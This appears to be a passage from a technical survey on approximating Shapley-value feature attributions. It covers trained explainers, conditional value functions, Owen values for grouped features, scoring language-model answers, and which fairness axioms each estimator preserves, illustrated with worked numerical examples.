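Alkhatib and colleagues also state that if the leftover penalty falls to ε², a null player receives at most 2ε, and every coalition's attributions add up to within (2n + 1)ε of its value. The second bound, if correct, would put each attribution within 2(2n + 1)ε of the exact SHAP value.

Neither bound holds in general, because the proof treats ε² as a limit on every coalition's squared gap when it is only an average. Suppose a model with 100 features always predicts 0, and the network gives 1 to one feature and −1/99 to each of the others. The penalty is 0.098, so ε is 0.31. Every feature is a null player and should receive at most 0.62, but one receives 1. The bound on coalitions can fail by much more. If the attributions miss the value of one coalition of 50 features by 1 and fit all others exactly, the average penalty is about 4 × 10^-32. The last line of the proof also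 bounds the null player's share by 2ε², although its steps give 2ε.

The equality behind ViT Shapley's theorem gives a correct replacement. If the prediction is 0 when all features are missing, the error vector for an input has length at most ε√(2H_{n−1}), where ε² is the penalty for that input. This is 3.2ε for 100 features. But ε² includes L*, so ε² does not approach zero unless the predictor becomes additive. For the coin model, ε² is at least 6, so the bound is 4.2 even if the attributions are exact.

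### Learning the distribution of missing features

Even a perfectly trained explainer returns only the SHAP values of the game it was trained on. If that game uses the conditional value function, training first requires an estimate of the model's expected output for every set of known features.

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley train a version of the model on inputs with randomly masked features. Jethani and colleagues note that the best possible masked model outputs exactly the conditional expectation. The masked model gives v(S) in a single run, but it works for only one original model. A generative model learns the distribution of the features instead, so it can be used with any model trained on the same data.

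One such generative model is the variational autoencoder, which treats each row of data as the output of a network that receives a few hidden random numbers. The probability of a row is an integral over these numbers that is too hard to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on it, using a second network that estimates which hidden numbers produced the row. The variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC) is trained with random sets of features masked, so one model can fill in the missing features for any coalition. Averaging the explained model's outputs over K sampled completions gives an estimate of v(S).

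*Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces EmSHAP. A network assigns an energy to each complete row, and the row's probability is proportional to exp(−energy). Computing a conditional probability from these energies requires a sum over all completions of the known features, which EmSHAP estimates from samples that a second network proposes.

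For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues state that

average error in v(S) ≤ √(π/(2K)) + ε₂

The first term accounts for the noise from drawing K completions. It is 0.125 for K = 100 and 0.0125 for K = 10,000, which is about 2.5 times larger than necessary. An output in this range has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the noise is at most 1/(2√K). The second term, ε₂, is the error in the learned distribution. By the argument of Biccari and colleagues, the average error of a SHAP value is at most twice the bound.

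The theorem assumes that the learned conditional probabilities are within a small percentage of the true ones everywhere, so it does not show that ε₂ is small. The assumption is supported by results that a sufficiently large network can represent almost any distribution, but these do not guarantee that training finds such a network. The assumption also fails when some combinations never occur. In the moving company's data, no woman lifts well, but an energy-based model gives every combination some probability. If the model treats 2% of good lifters as women, v({lifter}) falls from 1 to 0.98, and the SHAP values change from 0.05 each to 0.06 for being male and 0.04 for lifting.

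The bound for VAEAC has a third term, δ, because the autoencoder uses one network to estimate the latent variables for all rows instead of finding the best estimate for each row. Lu and colleagues conclude that EmSHAP has the tighter bound, but this follows only if ε₂ is the same for both methods, which they do not prove.

Lu and colleagues checked the EmSHAP bound on a small example with three periodic features and a random forest, where the two errors together stayed below the bound for every coalition. They lacked exact SHAP values for four real tasks, which included classifying images and predicting the oil temperature of electrical transformers. For these tasks, they measured how the model's output changed when they replaced the top-ranked features, which does not measure the error in v(S).

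### Energy-based cooperative games

In 2021, Bian and colleagues proposed a variational alternative to the Shapley value itself. They treat the game as a probability distribution in which each coalition S has probability proportional to exp(v(S)/T). The temperature T controls how much more likely higher-value coalitions are.

Working with this distribution directly requires all 2^n coalitions. The mean-field approximation replaces it with the closest distribution in which each feature i joins independently with some probability p_i. The best probabilities satisfy

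p_i = σ( D_i(p)/T )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and D_i(p) is feature i's average marginal contribution when every other feature j is present with probability p_j. Mean-field iteration starts with all probabilities at 1/2, computes every D_i, updates the probabilities and repeats until they settle. The final D_i is the variational index of feature i.

For the coins, D_1 = 4 + 6p_2, D_2 = 2 + 6p_1 and D_3 = 0. With T = 10, the iteration gives:

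| | p_1 | p_2 | D_1 | D_2 | D_3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| After one update | 0.668 | 0.622 | 7.73 | 6.01 | 0 | 13.74 |
| After two updates | 0.684 | 0.646 | 7.88 | 6.11 | 0 | 13.98 |
| Limit | 0.688 | 0.649 | 7.89 | 6.13 | 0 | 14.02 |

The mean-field approximation is accurate here, as the true probabilities that features 1 and 2 are present are 0.684 and 0.646. But the variational index does not approximate the SHAP values and does not sum to 12.

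The Banzhaf value is the first row of such a table in any game, because probabilities of 1/2 make all coalitions equally likely. The Shapley value comes from the same first step, but with every feature starting at the same probability t and D_i averaged over all t from 0 to 1. This is the random arrival time argument behind QuadraSHAP. The two values agree for the coins because only pairs of features interact. They differ if, for example, three features are worth 6 together and nothing otherwise, since each then has a Shapley value of 2 and a Banzhaf value of 1.5.

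The index depends strongly on T. As T grows, the probabilities stay near 1/2 and the index approaches the Banzhaf value. With T = 1, the coins' index is about 10, 8 and 0, close to what each feature adds when all the others are present. In large games, a program must estimate the D_i by sampling coalitions at every step, so the index takes at least as much computation as estimating Shapley values by sampling.

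### What a trained network guarantees on an unseen input

For a single new input, the SHAP values estimated by a network such as FastSHAP are guaranteed only to have the correct sum, and only if the program adjusts them. The adjustment requires evaluating the full and empty coalitions.

The loss on held-out data estimates L, which loosely bounds the average error on new inputs from the same distribution through ViT Shapley's theorem. A program can also measure the average squared error without exact SHAP values, by using unbiased estimates. For each held-out input, it computes two independent estimates, subtracts each from the network's output, multiplies the two differences feature by feature, and adds up the products. If the network returns 6 for feature 1 of the coin model, whose exact SHAP value is 7, an estimate from a single ordering gives a difference of 2 or −4, with a mean of −1.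 The product of two independent differences therefore averages 1, which is the true squared error, (6 − 7)².

An average can still hide bad cases. By Markov's inequality, up to one input in ten may have an error ten times the average.

The published tests on new inputs are encouraging. ViT Shapley's best network had a loss of 4.318 on test pictures and 4.309 on the validation pictures that Covert and colleagues used to choose it. The networks trained on noisy estimates also remained accurate on pictures outside their training set. But all these new inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs, so the tests don't show whether the networks are accurate on unusual inputs like (−1,−1,1) in the coin example.

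A user who needs more certainty about one input can treat the network's attributions as an additive surrogate and correct them by sampling, as Witter and colleagues do with fitted surrogates. For the coins at (1,1,1), correcting the network's 6, 4 and 2 gives an expected squared error of 42/M after M draws, compared with 158/M for the same estimator without the network. At (−1,−1,1), where the other network returned −5, −3 and 8, using the network raises the expected squared error from 38/M to 132/M.

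## Reducing the number of features in language and vision models

Every method described so far needs more computation as the number of features grows. An analyst can reduce that number before running any of them by treating a whole sentence or image region as one feature.

A language model prompt of 2,000 tokens (words and word fragments) might contain 100 sentences in ten passages. The table assumes, for illustration, that scoring one coalition takes one second. It uses the Hoeffding guarantee for permutation sampling (contributions within a range of 1, errors of at most 0.05 with 95% probability) and the budget of ten evaluations per feature from Musco and Witter's tests.

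| Features | Permutation sampling with guarantee | Ten evaluations per feature | Every coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 4.5 million (52 days) | 20,000 (5.6 hours) | about 10^602 |
| 100 sentences | 165,900 (46 hours) | 1,000 (17 minutes) | about 10^30 |
| 10 passages | 11,990 (3.3 hours) | 100 (under 2 minutes) | 1,024 (17 minutes) |

The price falls in the same way. Sampled coalitions contain about 1,000 tokens on average, so at an assumed dollar per million input tokens, meeting the guarantee costs about $4,500 with tokens as features and $166 with sentences. With ten passages, evaluating every coalition costs about a dollar and leaves no sampling error. SPEX and ProxySHAP can handle 1,000 features or more, but they rely on the game having a structure their surrogates can fit.

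Larger features can be useful for reasons besides reducing computation. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how worked examples in a prompt help a model solve mathematical problems. It uses whole mathematical expressions as features because the meaning of a single token varies with its context.

### Dividing credit among groups first

A sentence can be scored by removing it as a unit or by combining the scores of its tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the token scores. Averages do not add up to the prediction minus the baseline. In the coin model, coins 1 and 2 together account for 12, but their average score is 6.

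Summing the token scores in a sentence preserves the total attribution, but the result can differ from the score we get by treating the sentence as a single feature. For example, suppose three features are worth 6 together and any smaller subset is worth 0. Each feature has a Shapley value of 2, so the values of features 1 and 2 sum to 4. If we treat those two as a single player, that player and feature 3 get 3 each.

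The Owen value, another rule from cooperative game theory, divides a group's score among its members. It averages marginal contributions over only the orderings in which each group's members join consecutively. In the game worth 6, grouping features 1 and 2 leaves four orderings: 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 3, 1, 2; and 3, 2, 1. Feature 3 comes last in two of them and gets 3, while features 1 and 2 each come last in one and get 1.5 apiece.

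| Game | Shapley values | Owen values with features 1 and 2 grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 6 only when all three are present | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 3 |
| Three-player example from Rozemberczki and colleagues | 5.33, 8.33, 11.33 | 5.75, 8.75, 10.5 |
| Coin model | 7, 5, 0 | 7, 5, 0 |

The coin model's values stay the same because its features interact only in pairs. Reversing an allowed ordering gives another allowed ordering, so each member of a pair still comes after the other in half of them. Owen and Shapley values therefore agree in every game without interactions among three or more features.

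Groups can contain smaller groups, down to single features. The partition explainer in the SHAP library uses such a hierarchy, usually a tree that splits each group in two. At every level, the other half of the split is either entirely present or entirely absent, so a feature at depth d has only 2^d coalitions to join. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a balanced tree needs about 4^d evaluations. This is the square of the number of features, consistent with the quadratic growth given in SHAP's manual. Computing exact Owen values takes roughly 10,000 evaluations for 100 sentences. For 2,000 tokens it takes about 4 million, only slightly fewer than the 4.5 million that the sampling guarantee requires.

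According to the manual, grouping also helps with correlated features, because a group's total credit does not depend on how the model behaves when only part of the group is present. For example, if "New" and "York" form a group, inputs that contain only one of them affect how the two words share their credit, but not the total.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) states a stronger property, that every member of a group gets zero if adding the whole group never changes the output. In fact, only the group's total must be zero. For example, suppose feature 1 adds 1 to the output when feature 2 is absent, and feature 2 cancels that effect. The pair adds nothing, but the Owen values are 0.5 and −0.5.

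### Choosing image regions

ViT Shapley divides an image into 196 equal-sized patches. The partition explainer repeatedly halves the image into rectangles, which may cut through objects. ShapBPT builds its tree from the image's content, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging neighbouring regions, with a preference for merged regions that are small, compact and uniform in colour. A few splits may then be enough to separate an object of one colour from its background.

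Both programs repeatedly split the region with the largest total attribution until they reach their budget, and they divide each unsplit region's attribution equally among its pixels. This can hide important pixels. If one half of a region contributes 5 and the other −5, the total is 0 and the program may never split the region.

Rashid and colleagues compared the two trees with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. They report that ShapBPT matched objects' outlines better and that 20 people preferred its explanations. Neither result measures how far the explanations are from the pixels' Shapley values. A tree built from colour boundaries tends to match an object's outline even if the classifier relies on only part of the object. Rashid and colleagues also call their Owen values "Shapley values", so readers need to check which quantity they are looking at.

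### Coalitions of nearby words

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, keep every word as a separate feature but let only nearby words join its coalitions. L-Shapley (L for local) computes a word's Shapley value in a smaller game containing only the word and its k neighbours on each side. For n words, this takes about 2^(2k) × n evaluations. For n = 2,000, that is 8,000 evaluations when k = 1 and about 2 million when k = 5.

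L-Shapley with k = 1 returns the exact values 7, 5 and 0 if the coins are in the order 1, 2, 3. If coin 3 is between the other two, L-Shapley never evaluates coins 1 and 2 together when scoring either of them, so it misses their interaction and returns 4, 2 and 0.

C-Shapley, where C stands for connected, uses only unbroken runs of words. For a film review that contains "not heartwarming", it would skip the coalition "It not heartwarming", which rarely occurs in real text. A run of u words has weight 2/(u(u+1)(u+2)), the share of orderings in which the word being scored joins after the rest of the run but before the two words that border it. The amount of computation grows with k² × n.

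The paper proves error bounds for a value function that uses average log-probability to measure how well a subset S of the words predicts the model's output. The proof assumes that each word is nearly independent of distant words, given any subset of the nearby words, and that this remains true when the output is also known. Both conditions are needed because the first doesn't imply the second. For example, if a model returns the product of two independent coin flips, each scored as 1 or −1, then once the output is known, each flip determines the other.

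The number ε limits the remaining dependence, measured as the average absolute logarithm of the ratio between a joint probability and the product of the separate probabilities. Dropping the distant words from a coalition changes a marginal contribution by at most 2ε on average, one ε for each condition. The expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε, because the set of nearby words that satisfies the assumption may be smaller than the neighbourhood, and the comparison then has to be made twice. The bound for C-Shapley is 6ε if the word is also nearly independent of words that do not touch the run.

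The bound for C-Shapley fails with the published weights, because they are correct only for runs that have a bordering word on both sides, and runs at the edge of the neighbourhood do not. With k = 1, the weights add up to 0.53 instead of 1, so a word that adds 1 to every coalition gets a value of 0.53 even when ε is 0. Giving the edge runs larger weights fixes this.

Nobody can calculate ε for real text, and it may be large in a long prompt, where a name on the first page can determine what a pronoun on the third refers to. The bounds also do not cover the experiments, which replaced missing words with padding instead of computing conditional probabilities. The experiments measured how much a classifier's confidence fell after the top-ranked words were masked. L-Shapley did best on film reviews and C-Shapley on questions from Yahoo, each with four evaluations per word.

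### Removing text

A language model can run on partial input because it accepts prompts of different lengths. But different ways of removing a word define different cooperative games. Suppose a model gives the review "The film was not good" a 90% probability of being negative. Deleting "not" leaves a positive review, and the probability might fall to 5%. Replacing it with a blank leaves the missing word uncertain, and the probability might fall only to 40%. The marginal contribution of "not" to the other four words is then 0.85 with deletion and 0.5 with a blank.

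*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that deleting words often breaks the grammar and makes generated answers erratic. It instead replaces them with neutral words that another language model generates to fit the sentence. This keeps the text natural, but the attributions depend on which replacements the second model generates. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces missing tokens with a special mask token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention to the missing tokens, so the remaining ones keep their positions.

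The model may treat grey patches that hide parts of an image as real objects, while blurring leaves coarse shapes visible. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs the hidden regions and reruns the model on the altered image at each step.

### Scoring the answer

The value function must also assign a number to each coalition, but a language model returns text. One solution is to keep the model's answer to the full prompt and measure that answer's log-probability under each reduced prompt. The model then doesn't have to generate new text for each coalition, and repeated runs give the same score apart from small numerical differences.

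Using the log-probability instead of the probability as v(S) changes the attributions. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.0001 without either of two sentences, 0.01 with only sentence A, and 0.5 with only sentence B or with both. Sentence A gets 1% of the credit if v(S) is the probability, but 27% if v(S) is the log-probability, because a hundredfold increase then counts the same however small the starting probability.

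SalaMAnder multiplies the average log-probability of the answer by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are never positive, so this formula scores a correct answer below a wrong one, and an expression that turns a wrong answer into a correct one would get a negative contribution. The paper also describes the score as an average of logits (the model's raw outputs), which can be positive, so the code may not have this problem.

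Another solution is to generate a new answer for each coalition and measure its similarity to the original. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) did this in *llmSHAP* with prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embedding of the original answer. Answers that name different diseases can have similar embeddings, so this measures whether the answer stays on the same subject more than whether it stays correct.

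Generated answers also vary from run to run. If the program generates a new answer each time the Shapley formula uses v(S), the same coalition gets several values and the attributions no longer add up to the right total. Storing one answer per coalition restores the efficiency axiom and reduces model calls from about n × 2^n to 2^n. Naudot and colleagues caution that this can make the model look less random than it is, because another run would store different answers.

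Most of this noise comes from a few coalitions. With ten features and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each stored score, the noise in a SHAP value has a standard deviation of about 0.22σ. About 86% of its variance comes from the empty coalition, the full coalition, the feature alone and all features except that one. Across all ten features there are 22 such coalitions, and averaging several answers for each would remove most of the variance.

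Using a model to grade the answers adds noise. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search engine's answer, reports that similar answers can get different grades. It therefore splits the displayed answer into key points, has a model rate how well each source supports each point, and computes all coalition values from these ratings. The attributions then describe how the sources support that one answer, not how the answer would change without a source.

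### Shapley Context Pruning

Some systems retrieve documents and add them to a language model's prompt, and much of this text is irrelevant. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, rank the sentences by Shapley value and keep the highest-ranked ones. A language model would be too slow to score every coalition of sentences, so they train a small network with 3 million parameters to score them instead. They use questions for which people have marked the helpful sentences, and training pushes the Shapley values of those sentences above those of the others by a set margin.

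The program samples M orderings. If all coalition values lie between 0 and B, and the network is never off by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the error of every sentence's Shapley value is at most

B × √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2ε

The square-root term is Hoeffding's bound for contributions between −B and B, and the 2ε term is the bound that Biccari and colleagues proved for errors in v(S).

With the paper's 50 orderings, ten sentences and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.49B, almost half of the possible range. Reducing it to 0.05B would take about 4,800 orderings. But ten sentences have only 1,024 coalitions, so evaluating all of them would remove the sampling term and take about twice the 500 evaluations that 50 orderings use.

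The other term is harder to control. The paper does not measure ε, and training does not force ε to be small. Training only requires the network to rank the marked sentences above the rest, which it can do perfectly even if its values are far from the true ones.

The experiments also suggest that sampling is not the main limit on accuracy. In a test on 612 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, the program ranked a relevant sentence above an irrelevant one 71.9% of the time with 10 orderings, 75.0% with 50 and 75.2% with 150. BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 78.7%, and a larger network trained for ranking reached 86.0%.

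With half of the text pruned, GPT-5.4 answered 77.4% of the questions in the same dataset exactly right, compared with 79.1% with the full text and 73.4% when BM25 chose the sentences. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, the program ranked relevant sentences correctly 94.6% of the time when trained on that dataset, but exact answers fell from 53.3% with the full text to 44.1% with the pruned text. Chen, Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to labels that mark whole paragraphs as relevant, which led the network to value every sentence in them.

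## Which fairness properties each approximation keeps

The four axioms are the usual argument for SHAP values, but Shapley's theorem guarantees them only for exact values. An approximation may satisfy an axiom on every run, only on average over its random draws, or only up to an error that depends on how well some model fits. The difference matters to anyone who acts on a single explanation, because one run can give an irrelevant feature a score of 2 even if its score would average 0 over many runs.

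| Method | Efficiency | Null player | Symmetry | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | every run | every run | on average | every run |
| Marginal contributions sampled separately for each feature | on average | every run | on average | every run |
| Separate averages of coalitions with and without a feature (SVARM) | on average | on average | on average | every run |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | every run | only as the sample grows | on average | every run |
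| Expansion truncated at a fixed order | off by the dropped part of the prediction | exact | exact | exact |
| Tree surrogate without correction | approximate | approximate | approximate | approximate |
| Tree surrogate with correction | every run | on average | on average | on average |
| Trained explainer | every run, after an adjustment | approximate | approximate | approximate |
| Exact Owen values for groups | exact | exact | only within a group and between whole groups | exact |

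The additivity entries for sampling and regression apply when the program uses the same random draws for every game. Each estimate is then a weighted sum of coalition values with weights that do not depend on the game, so the estimates for two games add up to the estimate for their sum. With fresh draws for each game, additivity holds only on average.

### Why an ordering keeps the total

In the coin model, the contributions along the ordering 2, 3, 1 are 2 − 0, 2 − 2 and 12 − 2. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is 12 − 0. The same cancellation happens in every ordering, so the players' average contributions over any sample of orderings also add up to the exact total. A null player contributes 0 in every ordering, so its estimate is exactly 0.

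Sampling orderings does not always preserve symmetry. In a game worth 6 only when all three features are present, the last feature in each ordering gets the whole 6, so the estimates are equal only if each feature comes last equally often. This is impossible unless the number of sampled orderings is a multiple of three.

Game theorists call attributions of this kind random-order values. They average marginal contributions over any probability distribution on the orderings. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that such values keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom and relax only symmetry. A sample of orderings defines one such distribution, so a single run of permutation sampling satisfies those three axioms exactly. Owen values are also random-order values, because they average only over orderings that keep each group together. They can violate symmetry,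 which is why three interchangeable features could receive 1.5, 1.5 and 3 in the same game.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove a stronger property called additive recovery. If the game is a sum of separate games on disjoint groups of features, a single ordering gives each group exactly its correct total, because only the group's own members can change its part of the value. A null player is a group of one whose part is always 0. KernelSHAP lacks additive recovery even with paired sampling. In Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature test, paired KernelSHAP with 100 samples gave feature 1 an attribution of −0.859 instead of the exact −0.815.

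The total also depends on using the same orderings for every feature. Lundberg and Lee describe earlier methods that sample each feature's contributions separately. In the coin model, such a method might add feature 1 to {2} and feature 2 to {1}. Both features then receive the whole interaction, and the estimates are 10, 8 and 0, which add up to 18. It might instead add each feature to the empty coalition, giving estimates of 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 6. The total is right on average, and the null player always gets 0.

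A probabilistic value is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that may differ between players. Liu and colleagues note that every such value satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom, but in general neither efficiency nor symmetry. SVARM's estimates can also violate the null-player axiom. For example, if it compares {1,3}, worth 4, with {1,2}, worth 12, it estimates 4 − 12 = −8 for the irrelevant third coin.

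### Regression can credit an irrelevant feature

KernelSHAP's attributions sum to the correct total on every run because, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) points out, the constraint on their sum uses only the values of the empty and full coalitions. The framework of Chen and colleagues extends this to related estimators, since the sampled coalitions affect only how far each attribution deviates from an equal share of the total, and these deviations sum to zero.

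The null-player axiom can fail. Suppose the program samples only {1} and its complement {2,3} from the coin game, which gives x_1 = 7. The other two values must add up to 5, but nothing in the sample distinguishes features 2 and 3 because they always appear together. Musco and Witter break such ties by choosing the solution closest to the equal share, which gives 7, 2.5 and 2.5. The exact values are 7, 5 and 0, so feature 3, the null player, gets 2.5 instead of 0.

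The problem remains even when the sample contains enough coalitions to determine every coefficient. For example, in a game with four features that is worth 6 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all known and 0 otherwise, feature 4 is a null player. Three coalitions and their complements are enough for a unique fit.

| Sampled with their complements | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
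| {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| {1}, {2}, {4} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first sample gives the null player a negative score, and the second breaks symmetry. Symmetry still holds on average, because KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP choose coalitions with probabilities that depend only on size. Swapping the labels of two interchangeable features changes neither the game nor the probability of any sample, so their estimates have the same distribution.

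The null-player axiom does not hold even on average. If KernelSHAP draws a single coalition from the coin game and breaks ties in the same way, its estimates average 5.5, 4.5 and 2 over the six possible draws, halfway between the exact values and the equal share of 4. This bias disappears as the sample grows. Mayer and Wüthrich observe that any finite sample may leave the coefficients undetermined, so one cannot call KernelSHAP unbiased without specifying a rule for ties.

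The regression weights also affect which properties hold. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model with weights chosen by rule of thumb, can violate efficiency or consistency.

### Exact axioms for a different game

The exact Shapley values of a surrogate satisfy all four axioms for the surrogate's game, but whether they satisfy them for the model's game depends on how well the surrogate fits the model.

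Dropping the term 6x1x2 from the coin model left attributions that add up to 6 instead of 12. The gap always equals the dropped part of the prediction, which here is 6 or −6 depending on the input. It averages to zero over inputs but is not zero for any of them.

A truncated expansion does better on the other axioms. A feature that the model ignores has a coefficient of 0 in every term, so its score is exactly 0. Cutting off the expansion at a fixed order also preserves symmetry, because interchangeable features appear in matching terms of the same order, which are kept or dropped together. Both results require exact coefficients. Estimating the coefficients from data will usually give an ignored feature a small nonzero score. Keeping only the largest terms can also break symmetry. For the model x1 + x2 at the input (1,1), keeping one term gives the two features scores of 1 and 0.

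Tree surrogates can also give all the credit to an irrelevant feature. Suppose a program has evaluated only the coalitions {1,2}, worth 12, and {1,3}, worth 4. A tree can fit both values with one split, returning 4 if feature 3 is known and 12 if it is not. In the tree's game, features 1 and 2 are null players and correctly receive 0, while feature 3 receives 4 − 12 = −8. But in the model's game, feature 3 is the only null player, and the total should be 12. A split on feature 2 would have fitted both values equally well.

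Errors on the empty and full coalitions distort the attributions most. If the surrogate is off by e on a single coalition of s features, the absolute errors in the n attributions add up to 2e/C(n,s), or to e if the coalition is empty or full. With 100 features and a coalition of 50, the total is about 2e × 10^-29. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) finds that its worst-case bound is reached when all the error is in the empty or full coalition. It also proves that when errors are spread randomly, the total attribution error is on average only proportional to the average error per coalition. A surrogate should therefore match the model exactly on the empty and full coalitions, which also guarantees efficiency.

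Correction by sampling also restores the total. When the program draws a coalition of s features, each member's estimate gains the residual times 1/(s × C(n,s)), and each of the n − s other features loses the residual times 1/((n − s) × C(n,s)). Both amounts are then divided by the drawing probability. The gains and losses cancel, so the draw doesn't change the total. If the program also adds the known residuals of the empty and full coalitions, efficiency holds on every run. The other axioms hold only on average, and only if the surrogate does not depend on the coalitions used to correct it. In the earlier example, the irrelevant coin received −3.33 one time in six and 0.67 otherwise.

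A similar problem arises when a program stores one language-model answer per coalition, as Naudot and colleagues describe. The exact Shapley values of the stored game satisfy all four axioms, but they usually give a nonzero score to a sentence that has no effect on the model's distribution of answers. The stored answers with and without that sentence still differ by chance, so it is not a null player in the stored game.

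Even an exact null-player guarantee applies to the game, not the model. In the moving company's conditional game, lifting received credit although its value never changed the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* notes that this credit violates Dummy, a separate axiom proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi that requires zero credit for any such feature.

### Spreading the shortfall equally

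The raw outputs of a trained explainer rarely add up to the right total. FastSHAP corrects this with additive efficient normalisation, a step that Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo introduced in 1998. It divides the shortfall equally among the features:

adjusted φ̂_i = φ̂_i + (1/n) × [ v(all features) − v(∅) − the sum of all the estimates φ̂_j ]

Jethani and colleagues prove that dividing the shortfall equally among the features never increases the squared error. The errors can be split into their average, which is the same for every feature, and deviations that sum to zero. The correction removes the average and leaves the deviations unchanged, so if the shortfall is g and there are n features, the squared error falls by exactly g²/n.

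In the coin model, the estimates 4, 2 and 0 add up to 6 less than they should, so each feature gains 2 and the estimates become 6, 4 and 2. The squared error falls from 18 to 6, a drop equal to the squared shortfall divided by the number of features (36/3 = 12). But the third coin's score, which was exactly right at 0, is now 2. The guarantee applies to the total squared error across all features, so an individual estimate can become less accurate.

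The proof also assumes that the program uses the true total. If the total it uses is off by e, the squared error changes by (e² − g²)/n, so the adjustment helps only if e is smaller in size than g. Suppose the program estimates the coin model's baseline as −6 instead of 0, as happened with the two sampled references earlier. It then changes 4, 2 and 0 to 8, 6 and 4 so that they sum to 18, and the squared error stays at 18.

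In practice, the step helps more during training than afterwards. The table gives the average distance between FastSHAP's outputs and converged KernelSHAP estimates on two of Jethani and colleagues' datasets.

| Use of the adjustment | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Only afterwards | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

Adding a penalty for wrong totals to the training objective generally made the results less accurate.

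When sampled estimates don't sum to the correct total, the gap can be split unequally among the features. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) adjusts features more when their estimates have higher variance, similar to a rule in the SHAP software. If the errors are independent, the best linear correction gives each feature a part of the gap proportional to its variance. For the separately sampled estimates 10, 8 and 0, the variances are 9, 9 and 0, so the correction subtracts 3 from each of features 1 and 2, and the result is exactly 7, 5 and 0. A null player keeps its zero because its sampled contributions never vary. The rule cannot correct errors that cancel in the sum, so it leaves the wrong estimates 10, 2 and 0 unchanged.

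Multiplying all the estimates by one factor also preserves zeros, but it can fail badly when the total is small. At the input (−1,−1,1), the coin model's total is 0, so rescaling estimates that have a nonzero sum would set every attribution to 0, although the exact values are −1, 1 and 0.

ViaSHAP's prediction is the sum of its attributions, so it satisfies efficiency without adjustment if the network predicts 0 when all features are missing. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the null-player and consistency properties hold at the global minimum of the training objective. As with FastSHAP, training may not reach that minimum.

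### Probably approximate Shapley fairness

*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) gives a deterministic approximation of Shapley values for weighted nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict by a weighted vote of the most similar training examples. The approximation satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom, and it comes with an interval that always contains the exact value. The paper argues that an ideal approximation should preserve at least these two properties, since fairness is the main reason to use the Shapley value. Determinism alone does not guarantee symmetry. For example, a program that always uses the ordering 1, 2, 3 is deterministic but breaks symmetry.

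Most estimators for general models cannot meet this standard. In 2023, Zijian Zhou and co-authors proposed a weaker one, probably approximate Shapley fairness. It allows the estimate for feature i an error of

t_i = ε₁|φ_i| + ε₂

where ε₁ is a relative tolerance and ε₂ an absolute one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates must satisfy three conditions:

- A null player's estimate is within ε₂ of zero.
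- The estimates of two interchangeable features i and j differ by at most t_i + t_j.
- If feature i contributes at least as much as feature j to every coalition, and more to some, its estimate is not below j's by more than t_i + t_j.

All three follow if every estimate is within its tolerance. The probability of this depends on the fidelity score, which compares the size of a Shapley value with the noise in its estimate:

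F_i = (|φ_i| + ξ)² / variance of φ̂_i, with ξ = ε₂/ε₁

By Chebyshev's inequality, an unbiased estimate misses the tolerance with probability at most 1/(ε₁² F_i). The constant ξ keeps the score above zero for features whose Shapley value is zero.

In the coin model with M sampled orderings, setting ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1 gives ξ = 1. The contributions of features 1 and 2 each have variance 9, so their scores are 64M/9 ≈ 7.1M and 36M/9 = 4M. Feature 3 has no noise. The chances that features 1 and 2 miss the tolerance are at most about 14/M and 25/M, so 782 orderings are enough for all three conditions to hold with at least 95% probability.

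Feature 2 has the lowest score, which limits the guarantee. Greedy active estimation therefore draws the next marginal contribution for whichever feature currently has the lowest estimated score. A feature's score grows in proportion to its number of samples, so the best allocation makes the scores equal by giving each feature samples in proportion to σ_i²/(|φ_i| + ξ)². In the coin model, feature 1 gets 36% of the samples, feature 2 gets 64%, and feature 3 gets none after the initial estimates.

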